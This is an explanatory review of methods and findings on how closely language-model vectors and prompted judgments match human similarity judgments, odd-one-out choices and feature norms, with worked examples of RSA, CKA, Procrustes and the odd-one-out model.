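# How far language model representations agree with human concepts

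## Terms and methods for comparing a model with people

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They represent each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and researchers compare the relations among these vectors with the relations among human concepts. The pattern of relations among a person's or a model's concepts is called its conceptual structure. For example, people find a lion more like a tiger than like a hammer, and 8 closer to 9 than to 2. Psychologists have recorded such relations for decades by collecting similarity judgments, lists of properties and ratings, and neuroscientists have added brain recordings. Agreement is a measured statistical match between model data and human data on the same items. Many papers call it "alignment", a word that also means making AI systems do what people intend.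 Agreement does not by itself mean that the model and the person share a concept.

### Vectors inside a model

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word or a text. The older programs word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. A large language model also starts from a fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), but then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's vector with information from the tokens around it, usually the earlier ones. The updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. After a few layers, "bank" has one hidden state in "river bank" and another in "savings bank", so researchers call these vectors contextual.

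A large model has no single vector for "lion", because the vector depends on the layer, sentences and averaging method the researcher chooses. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) built each concept's vector from 72 prompts. They averaged the hidden states over texts that express the concept, subtracted the average over texts that do not, and repeated this at several layers.

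### Why text alone could give vectors that reflect meaning

Nothing in ordinary text labels a lion as an animal. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with different meanings also differ in the words that surround them, and J. R. Firth gave the idea its slogan: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". This is the distributional hypothesis. For static embeddings it has a fairly exact form. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j turn up in the same short stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) the overall frequency of each. Their pointwise mutual information is

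PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

It is 0 when the two words meet only as often as chance predicts, and 0.69 when they meet twice as often. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on their earlier proof that programs like word2vec learn a compressed version of a table M whose entries approximate these values. The compression keeps the strongest patterns in the table (its top eigenvectors φ₁, φ₂, …, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …), and the vector for word i is

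wᵢ = ( φ₁(i)√|λ₁|, φ₂(i)√|λ₂|, …, φ_d(i)√|λ_d| )

"Lion" and "tiger" get similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence, because both occur near words like "prey" and "zoo" and so have similar rows in the table. Karkada and colleagues tested something close to this by removing every sentence that mentioned two months of the year together. The vectors for the months kept their arrangement at moderate vector lengths, because many other words vary with the season and still provide the information.

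A large language model learns from much more than pairs of words, so the formula is not proven to hold for it. But Karkada and colleagues also found the shapes it predicts in the hidden states of large models. Some agreement with people should therefore be expected, because people wrote the text the models learn from.

### Measuring vectors and prompting for judgments

To find out how close "lion" and "tiger" are for a model, a researcher can measure its hidden states or ask it the same question that people answered. The model's reply is called a prompted judgment. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare researchers who use prompted judgments to psychologists before modern brain imaging, who inferred mental representations from reaction times, errors and similarity judgments. Outsiders can use only prompted judgments with many leading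 models, because the companies keep the weights private.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) prompted all 77 models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, even though the models were open and their hidden states could have been examined instead. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. An algorithm then turned the answers into vectors, placing objects closer together the more often the model had picked them as similar. The researchers chose prompting partly because there is no general method for finding which parts of a model carry its knowledge of word meanings, so the result of comparing hidden states depends on which parts are examined. They also thought it fairer to give people and models the same test.

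A model's answers depend on more than its conceptual structure. Ku and colleagues warn that the phrasing of a question can cause a failure unrelated to the underlying ability. Hidden states can also contain information that never affects an answer. A model's answers can therefore agree with people when its hidden states do not, or the reverse, so a figure for "agreement" means little unless the reader knows which of the two was measured.

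### Comparing tables of similarities

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For (3, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine is 5 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.71. Doubling the length of either vector does not change the cosine. Adding the same vector to every word's vector does change it, so *Representational models*, a paper on methods for brain data, recommends Euclidean (straight-line) distance over cosine.

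A cosine of 0.71 is not on the same scale as a rating of 5 out of 7, and the thousands of entries in a hidden state have no counterparts in a person's answers. The solution comes from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for this match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things represented, whatever the individual representations are like.

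Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, made this into a standard method for neuroscience, where nobody could tell which unit of a computer model ought to correspond to which channel of a brain recording. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes that pairing unnecessary. The researcher writes down the similarity of every pair of items for people, does the same for the model, and correlates the two lists. With n items there are m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The usual statistic is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank of each pair. If no two pairs tie and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

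ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( m(m² − 1) )

Take lion, tiger, hammer and saw, which give six pairs, with invented ranks from 1 (least similar) to 6 (most similar).

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lion–tiger | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| hammer–saw | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| lion–hammer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| lion–saw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tiger–hammer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| tiger–saw | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

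Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing ranks because there is seldom reason to expect the two sets of similarities to be proportional. They also found that, in simulated data, Spearman's coefficient was higher for two crude models, which only sorted items into categories, than for the model that had generated the data. Kendall's τ_A did not have this problem. It takes every two pairs of items and subtracts the share that the two lists put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. It gives 0.73 for the ranks above, so coefficients from different papers are not always comparable.

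One way to judge whether 0.89 is high is to shuffle the item labels on the model's side and compute the correlation again. Four items allow 24 labellings, including the correct one, and three of the 24 give 0.89 or more, so the result is unremarkable (p = 3/24, or 0.125). One of the three, which swaps lion with saw and tiger with hammer, gives a correlation of 1. Four items are far too few for this test; the toolbox of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20. Shuffling also shows what correlation to expect by chance, which can be well above zero. Cowley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a model's vectors for states of water and its vectors for Celsius temperatures, but wrong labels still gave an average of 0.31. Their items were steps between words, such as icy water to boiling water, and two steps that share an endpoint tend to be similar under any labelling.

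Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a relative of RSA that uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per vector entry, after subtraction of each column's mean, and let Y be the same for the other system. Then K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of items in the first system, L = YYᵀ holds those of the second, and

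CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long vector, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that CKA leaves the analyst fewer decisions than RSA, which doesn't specify which distance or correlation to use. But the paper also cites a 2023 result that CKA can take arbitrary values with little change in what a network computes.

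### Fitting one set of vectors to the other

Instead of comparing tables of pairs, a researcher can try to lay one set of points on top of the other. For people this requires vectors fitted to their judgments. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection, the shift and the single scale factor that bring the model's points as near as possible to the human ones. The score is

R² = 1 − (residual sum of squares) / (total sum of squares)

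The residual sum adds up the squared distances that remain between matching points, and the total sum adds up the squared distances of the human points from their average. An R² of 0.4 means that the fitted model points account for 40 percent of the variation in the human points. Unlike a correlation, this R² has no lower bound, according to *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026). It can fall far below zero if the analyst leaves out the scale factor and one set of points is much more spread out than the other.

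Regression allows a much freer fit. If X now holds the model's vectors and Y the human measurements, ridge regression looks for the weights B that minimise

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the second term penalises large weights and λ sets how heavily. The penalty matters because a hidden state often has more entries than the study has words, and ordinary regression can then fit any data at all, noise included. For the same reason researchers test the weights on items that they held out of the fitting.

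Regression from hidden states has two main uses in this field. A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a property, such as the size of an animal or the year of an event, from the hidden states. An encoding model uses the hidden states to predict brain activity recorded while people read or hear the same words that were given to the language model. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on held-out data.

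### Which differences each method ignores

Each of these scores ignores some differences between two systems. The table below follows the comparisons by Kornblith and colleagues and those in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

| Method | Changes to the model's vectors that leave the score the same | Changes that can alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA with cosine and Spearman | rotation, uniform scaling, any distortion that keeps the pairs in order | shifting all vectors, stretching some directions |
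| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling, shifting | stretching some directions |
| Procrustes with a scale factor | rotation, uniform scaling, shifting | stretching, even if the pairs stay in order |
| Linear regression from the model | any invertible linear map, stretching included | nonlinear distortion, loss of information |

(With a ridge penalty the last row holds only approximately, because the penalty falls harder on directions with small values.)

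Researchers disagree about whether a score should ignore every invertible linear map. Those in favour argue that the next layer of a network could undo such a map and produce the same output. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that the representations of networks trained from different random starts vary most along similar directions, so scale reflects something the networks learned. They also prove that a score with this invariance gives the same result for all sets of vectors with at least as many independent directions as there are items. Such a score therefore can't distinguish between models when 128 words are represented by vectors of several thousand entries.

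The choice between regression and RSA matters just as much for comparisons with people. Suppose a model's vectors for animals vary a lot with size and only slightly with danger, while people sort the same animals mostly by danger. Regression can recover danger almost perfectly because it can scale up small differences between the vectors. RSA gives a low score because the similarities between the model's vectors depend mostly on size. Both results are correct. Regression tests what information the vectors contain, while RSA tests how much weight each distinction has, which is closer to what psychologists usually mean by conceptual structure.

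### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other, and brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach on a given dataset. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on it for RSA. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table of similarities with the average over everyone, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average, which is slightly too low because the average then rests on less data.

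Many papers divide a model's score by the ceiling, so a score of 0.45 with a ceiling of 0.60 is reported as 0.75. The raw score is still useful because the divided score doesn't show how high the ceiling is. A model that reaches the ceiling has matched everything the data can show, but if the ceiling is low, that may not be much, and better data are needed.

A score can be statistically significant even when it is well below the ceiling. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, all but one of the candidate models passed a significance test, though several had very small correlations with the data. They call passing "a very low bar" for an account of what a brain represents. A language model trained on human writing should pass easily in most domains, so a significant score may show little about the model's concepts.

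## Similarity judgments about words and objects

In the oldest tests of this kind, people rate how close pairs of words are in meaning, and the researcher correlates their average ratings with the cosine similarities of a model's vectors. WordSim-353, a set of 353 pairs from the early 2000s, was a standard test for static embeddings, but its ratings mix similarity with relatedness. Coffee and cup are closely related because people drink coffee from cups, but they are not similar in the way coffee and tea are. For a later test, SimLex-999, people were asked to rate similarity alone, so a pair like coffee and cup should score low.

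Static embeddings do poorly on SimLex-999 because words that are only related, like "coffee" and "cup", also occur near the same words. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.46 between fastText and the human ratings. Vectors from LLaMA 3 70B, an open large language model, reached 0.78 when the researchers built them from definitions of the words.

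People may also use rating scales differently, so that one person's 5 is another person's 7. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares word similarities in people and language models, avoids this problem by having people choose which of two words is closer to a third.

### From odd-one-out choices to dimensions

The main dataset of choices among three items comes from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects with everyday names in American English. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), 12,340 people looked at three photographs at a time and chose the object least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices, equal to about 0.44 percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so they needed a method to infer the similarity of objects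 that nobody had compared directly.

Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, had introduced one. It gives every object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects i and j is the dot product of their lists, xᵢ · xⱼ, and the probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is

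P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [ exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ) ]

Take a robin, a cat and an aeroplane, with invented weights on three dimensions.

| Object | Animal | Flies | Vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cat | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The robin and the cat share only the animal dimension, so their similarity is 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68. The robin and the aeroplane share only flying, which gives 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80, and the cat and the aeroplane share nothing, which gives 0. The exponentials of these numbers are 5.37, 2.23 and 1, and they add up to 8.59. The probability of being the odd one out is therefore 5.37/8.59, or 0.62, for the aeroplane, 0.26 for the cat and 0.12 for the robin.

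The third object strongly affects which two objects people pair. If a hammer, which has zero weight on all three dimensions, replaces the cat, the probability that people pair the robin with the aeroplane rises from 0.26 to 0.53. Over many triplets these context effects average out, leaving an overall similarity for each pair.

Nobody chooses the dimensions in advance. An algorithm starts with 100 random weights per object and adjusts them to minimise

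−Σ log P(the choice a person made) + λ Σ |x|

The left-hand sum is small when the rule gives a high probability to the choices people made. The right-hand sum is a penalty on the total of all the weights, so a weight stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Because no weight can be negative, two objects are similar only if they share some property, and a high weight means that the object has a lot of that property. Researchers can then name a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

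An earlier dataset of 1.46 million choices had produced 49 dimensions, with names such as "animal-related" and "colorful". The full dataset produced 66. Some of the new dimensions were narrower versions of old ones, such as dessert instead of food. One old dimension, which had mixed plants with the colour green, split in two.

The 66 dimensions correctly predict 64.1 percent of choices that the algorithm had not used, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Accuracy is limited because people disagree about many triplets. Even someone who knew the exact probabilities for the robin, the cat and the aeroplane would predict only 62 percent of the answers. Hebart and colleagues put the noise ceiling at about 68 percent, based on how well different people agree. They also gave some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 triplets apart, and estimated a ceiling of 86 percent for predicting a person's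 choice from their own earlier choice. That is an upper bound because the repeats came so soon, but it suggests that people differ from each other in stable ways. The 66 dimensions describe an average over thousands of people, so a model could match the dimensions well without matching any one person.

### The same triplets for two models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models that newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-3.5, a language model, received the name and a short description of each object. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model that can process pictures as well as text, received the photographs. The researchers then applied the algorithm above to each model's answers, so the resulting dimensions summarise prompted judgments, not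 hidden states.

The researchers kept the top 66 dimensions for both models to match the human set, so that number is not a finding about the models. Predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions.

| Measure | Language model | Multimodal model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own choices predicted by own dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
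| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The accuracies at the top of the table measure how well each model's dimensions predict that model's own choices, not how well the model agrees with people. They are above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, so each model's choices follow a consistent pattern. For the category test, the researchers averaged the weights of the objects in each of 18 categories, such as animals, furniture and weapons, and assigned each left-out object to the category with the nearest average. The language model did better on this test than the multimodal model, although fewer of its dimensions matched human ones.

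The matching dimensions are mostly categories, such as animals, food, electronics and transport. The dimensions found only in people are mostly visual, such as white, red, black, tubular, spherical and grid-like. Both models also have dimensions for narrower categories that people's choices did not separate, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, and GPT-3.5 has one for frozen treats and another for hot drinks. People can tell a vegetable from a nut, but in this task they seem to have treated both simply as food. The last row of the table gives the number of dimensions needed to keep 95 to 99 percent of the predictive performance. By this measure, people's choices also drew on more properties of each object than the models' did.

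How much agreement this shows depends on the correlation required to count a dimension as shared. Du and colleagues count 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they accept any correlation above 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, one dimension accounts for 4 percent of the variation in the other. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, which is still only 16 percent of the variation, fewer than half of the language model's dimensions have a human counterpart.

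The study's design also partly explains the missing colour dimensions. People saw photographs, which showed each object's colour, while GPT-3.5 read general descriptions that might not mention colour. Descriptions of the actual photographs brought the language model's choices closer to people's. But Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black, although it did have some for shape and for crowded or densely packed things. Missing information therefore can't explain Gemini's lack of colour dimensions, since it had the colours available but seldom used them to make its choices.

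Du and colleagues also tested two open models, whose vectors they could inspect, on all triplets of 48 objects. For the text-only Llama 3.1, similarities from prompted choices correlated 0.51 with human similarities, and cosine similarities from its last layer correlated 0.49. The two sets correlated only 0.55 with each other, so they differed considerably despite agreeing with humans about equally well. For Qwen2-VL, which also processes pictures, the correlations with human similarities were 0.70 for prompted choices and 0.42 for cosines. The cosines came from the part of the model that encodes pictures, so this gap may reflect what the rest of the model adds more than the use of prompting.

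Finally, they compared the dimensions with brain recordings from four people who had looked at photographs of everyday scenes. These photographs were not in THINGS, so the researchers estimated each one's 66 weights with a regression trained to predict the weights from the features of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. With RSA, the language model's dimensions reached about 60 percent of the human dimensions' score, and the multimodal model's reached about 85 percent. With an encoding model, the language model's dimensions reached 90 percent and the multimodal model's nearly equalled the human ones. The match was best in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

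These results are weaker evidence about GPT-3.5 than they seem. GPT-3.5 never processed the scenes, and the dimensions attributed to it are predictions from CLIP's features of the pictures. All three sets of weights came from those same features, so an encoding model should find similar information in each. The RSA scores are more informative, and GPT-3.5 was well behind on them.

### Vectors built from definitions

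Because a word like "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, Xu and colleagues gave their models definitions instead of single words. Each prompt listed some example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The model was supposed to produce "moon" after "Earth's natural satellite", for example. The researchers used the hidden state at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the model's vector for the concept. All the models were base models, trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions.

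Given descriptions of the THINGS objects, LLaMA 3 70B produced the right word for 79.5 percent of them after one example and for 89.5 percent after 24. To check whether it was just copying from the prompt, the researchers added an example that paired the same description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

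The similarities among the vectors also stabilized as the prompts included more examples. Xu and colleagues compared the similarities from shorter prompts with those from prompts with 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, even though the examples were chosen at random. With enough examples, the relations among the concepts therefore depended little on which other concepts were in the prompt.

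The researchers predicted human choices in THINGS by finding the two objects in each triplet with the most similar vectors and taking the third as the odd one out.

| Vectors | Human choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| fastText | 43.5% |
| DeConf | 49.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 52.4% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.7% |

LLaMA 3 covers a little over half of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, only slightly more than DeConf, which covers almost half. DeConf is an older, much simpler set of vectors that also uses dictionary knowledge, combining word2vec with the hand-made dictionary WordNet. FastText had neither definitions nor separate vectors for the senses of a word, so part of LLaMA's large lead over it may come from the definitions. LLaMA's lead over both was clearer on categories, where its vectors placed 90.6 percent of objects correctly, compared with 85.1 percent for DeConf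 and 77.9 percent for fastText.

LLaMA's vectors did worst on triplets where people had chosen mainly by colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues used regression to predict the 66 human dimensions from LLaMA's vectors, the predictions were again worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. The regression should have recovered colour information that was present but had too little weight, so the information seems to be mostly absent, at least from vectors built on short definitions. People again had photographs and the model had text, so the result doesn't show that a language model lacks knowledge of what colour a typical banana is.

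The odd-one-out rule, by contrast, uses the vectors unchanged. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes the same rule for vision models, and then a linear map, trained on the human choices, that moves the model's vectors towards the human ones. Such a map could raise LLaMA's 52 percent, but the higher score would no longer measure how the model's original vectors weight the differences between objects.

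### Whether the structure holds across tasks

If people have a stable conceptual structure, different ways of measuring it should give roughly the same result. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They had human data from three tasks:

- Belgian students had listed properties of each object in Dutch, and four raters had then checked which properties applied to which objects.
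- Eighteen Americans chose which of two objects was more similar to a third, 200 times each.
- Ten other Americans rated all 435 pairs of objects for similarity from 1 to 7.

The researchers used the results of each task to place every object in a three-dimensional space. They compared the spaces with a squared Procrustes correlation, which measures how much of the variation in one set of distances another set accounts for. Agreement was 96 percent between property lists and triplets, 84 percent between property lists and pair ratings, and 72 percent between triplets and pair ratings, despite the differences in language, country and decade.

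The researchers then gave GPT-3 the same tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in each human space GPT-3's answers accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human property lists | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's pair ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own property lists and triplets. Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. They relate this to the contextual vectors of such models, because changing the instructions can also change the conceptual structure. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the result as a fundamental difference between people and language models.

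The results support a narrower conclusion, that most of the incoherence comes from the pair ratings. GPT-3's answers matched people's well on the other two tasks, and those two tasks agreed with each other at 72 percent, as much as the least consistent pair of human tasks. The paper's conclusion lists the triplets among the poor matches to people, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 percent in its results. A model that used the 7-point rating scale badly would produce the same pattern even if its knowledge of tools and reptiles were coherent. Asking the models to reason before answering brought their answers closer to people's, but made those answers more consistent across tasks only in some models.

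Agreement between the human spaces is also easier to reach than it looks. Each space pools the answers of many people, which removes much of the noise. Different people did each task, so the study didn't test whether any individual is coherent across tasks. With only two categories, reptiles and tools, the division between living and nonliving things can produce high agreement by itself. The human spaces from triplets and pair ratings showed little structure within either category.

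Xu and colleagues' finding that similarities hardly change between prompts is compatible with the results of Suresh and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues changed only the examples in the prompt, while Suresh and colleagues changed the task. A model could easily have a stable structure for matching definitions to words and a different one for rating pairs. Suresh and colleagues tested GPT-3 and open FLAN models, which are now several generations old. Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 newer models, but only on triplets, and measuring coherence across tasks requires giving the same model at least two tasks.

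### Sarcasm, idioms and slang

Tools and reptiles are easy cases because their names mean much the same in most contexts. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, used whole sentences, many of them not meant literally. They wrote or collected 20 sentences of each of six kinds: conventional, emotional, funny, idiomatic, sarcastic and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas", meaning it is very good). They also made a version of each sentence without the relevant quality. Several models and 211 students rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether they were sarcastic, loud or concerning.

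The researchers averaged the 40 ratings over all sentences of one kind and correlated the human averages with the model's. They also used RSA to check whether sentences with similar human ratings also had similar model ratings. A model can do well on the averages by rating sarcastic sentences as sarcastic and insincere, without distinguishing between individual sarcastic sentences the way people do. GPT-4 had an overall correlation of 0.74 on the averages and 0.63 on RSA.

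Agreement was generally highest for conventional and emotional sentences and lower for idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang. The clearest failure was Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, whose RSA correlation for sarcastic sentences was 0.007. Gemma 4, a newer Google model with 31 billion parameters, was an exception to this pattern. It reached 0.71 on sarcasm and 0.69 on slang, though it remained relatively weak on idioms and jokes. Agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the Gemma models.

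With 20 sentences of each kind, individual figures like these can shift a lot by chance. The human baseline is also uncertain. Bollepally and colleagues measured agreement between two random groups of the students, and report correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 in one passage and 0.95 to 1.00 in another. Gemma 4 is almost at the human level on sarcasm if the lower range is correct, but well short of it if the higher one is.

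The study also bears on the dispute about coherence, because the researchers repeated the test with a slightly different prompt, which told the model to stay between 1 and 10 and to justify its rating in one sentence. GPT-4's overall RSA correlation with people rose from 0.63 to 0.64 and Gemma 2's from 0.61 to 0.65, but Llama 3.2's fell from 0.49 to 0.19. The instability that Suresh and colleagues found in GPT-3 still occurs in at least one later model, though GPT-4 and Gemma 2 showed little of it under this change of wording.

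## Properties that people list for objects

Similarity judgments show that people find a robin more similar to a cat than to a hammer, but not which properties they have in mind. To find out, psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concept. They compile the answers into tables called feature norms, with one row per concept and one column per property.

Ken McRae and colleagues published the most widely used English norms in 2005. They asked 725 people to list properties of everyday objects, including how a thing feels or smells and what people use it for. They kept a property only if at least five people had listed it for the same concept, which left 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, with about 13 properties per concept. The norms include the number of people who listed each property for a concept. *From distributional semantics to feature norms* (Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark,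 2015) gives the example of "cucumber", for which 25 people listed "a vegetable", 23 listed "is green" and 9 listed "has skin".

The Cambridge Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) followed nearly the same procedure with 123 people and 638 concepts. Erin Buchanan and colleagues (2019) covered more than 4,000 words, including verbs and abstract nouns. They split the answers into single words, so "found in kitchens" became "found" and "kitchen".

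The raw lists need a lot of cleaning, because people word the same property differently. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coconut, which some people call hairy and others furry. Coconuts, apes and rabbits all share a property if researchers merge the two words, but apes and rabbits may have no property of this kind in common if the words stay separate. The measured similarity between objects therefore depends partly on how researchers make such choices.

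The lists also leave out most of what people know. People write down what stands out, so the McRae norms do not include "has teeth" for cats or "has a tail" for bears. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and little else, but people who are asked directly, including Suresh and colleagues' participants, agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks.

### Predicting the lists from word vectors

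If a word's vector reflects what people know about a thing, a researcher should be able to predict from the vector which properties people list. Făgărășan and colleagues tested this with static embeddings and the McRae norms:

1. They took a vector x for each concept, usually of 300 numbers, and the concept's row y from the norms.
2. They set aside 138 concepts at random and kept 400 for training.
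3. On the training concepts, they fitted a linear map B, so that xB came as close as possible to y.
4. They applied the map to the vector of each held-out concept, which gave a predicted value for every property.
5. They ranked the properties by these values and compared the ranking with the properties people had listed.

Four hundred concepts are far too few to fit a map with about 758,000 weights, so the researchers used partial least squares regression. This method first reduces the vectors to 50 directions that vary most closely with the properties.

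Seaweed was one of the held-out concepts. The table shows its five highest-ranked properties.

| Rank | Predicted property | Listed in the norms? | Share correct so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | is edible | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | lives in water | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | is green | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | swims | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | is small | no | 2/5 |

The map placed seaweed nearest to shrimp, perch, trout and salmon, which explains why "swims" ranks so high. The usual score is average precision, which averages the share of correct predictions down to the rank of each listed property. If people had listed only "is edible" and "is green", which rank first and third, the score would be (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. But the second-ranked property, living in water, is also true of seaweed. If the norms had included it, the same predictions would have scored 1.

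The best vectors in the study, based on counts of which words occur in the same sentence in Wikipedia, had a mean average precision of 0.37 over all held-out concepts, compared with 0.29 for word2vec. No vectors could have reached 1, because 18.8 percent of the properties never occurred among the training concepts, so the map could not learn them.

The predictions identified a concept's general category better than the concept itself. For about half of the held-out concepts, the true row was among the 20 rows most similar to the predicted one, compared with 3.7 percent by chance. It was the most similar row for only about 3 percent. The predicted row for "horse", for example, was closest to those for cow, ox, sheep and donkey. The McRae norms do not cover abstract words, and the map failed completely on some of them. Its top properties for "love" were "an animal", "made of metal" and "is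 sharp".

In *Feature2Vec*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019) gave each property its own vector in the same space as the GloVe word vectors, near the words it applies to. They then ranked the properties by their cosine similarity to a held-out word. For a word with 12 listed properties, they counted how many of the top 12 predictions were on the list. The average was 35 percent for the McRae norms and 44 percent for the CSLB norms, a few points better than partial least squares. It was much higher, about 90 percent, for the concepts used in training.

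The training lists are very incomplete, which is part of the difficulty. In *Building a shared world*, Herbelot and Vecchi (2015) used a version of the McRae norms in which three annotators had marked whether each property is true of all, most, some, few or no members of a concept. Herbelot and Vecchi converted these labels to numbers, from 1 for "all" and 0.95 for "most" down to 0 for "no", and trained a map to predict them. A property that nobody had listed for a concept also counted as 0, so bears had no tails in the training data.

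The predictions correlated 0.35 with the annotations, well below the correlation of 0.62 between annotators. Herbelot and Vecchi then added a second dataset to the training, which had annotations for 72 animals on each of 54 properties. For the animals from the McRae norms, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.67, about equal to the agreement between people. For everything else it stayed at 0.35. The word vectors were the same both times, so they contained much more information about animals than the first result suggested.

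### Properties of appearance, sound and touch

Text might be a poor source of information about some kinds of property. People seldom write that a banana is curved, because readers already know. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, trained a classifier for each CSLB property that at least five concepts share, to decide from a word's static embedding whether the property applied.

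They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the chosen concepts that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct concepts that the classifier chose):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a classifier picks 10 concepts for "has whiskers" and 6 of them are among the 12 correct ones, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.55.

With GloVe vectors trained on web pages, the median score was higher for properties of category and function than for perceptual ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 8 to 24 percentage points. The interval was 7 to 21 points with word2vec and −1 to 16 points with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, so in the last case the difference could be zero.

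The perceptual properties also varied a lot. "Is chewy", "is triangular" and "is curved" scored below 50 percent, but "is juicy" and "is hard" scored above it, and many of the highest-scoring visual properties were parts, such as "has legs" and "has an engine". The "encyclopedic" properties, a mixed category that includes "is fresh" and "is filling", had the lowest median. The division between perceptual and other properties is therefore too crude to explain much by itself.

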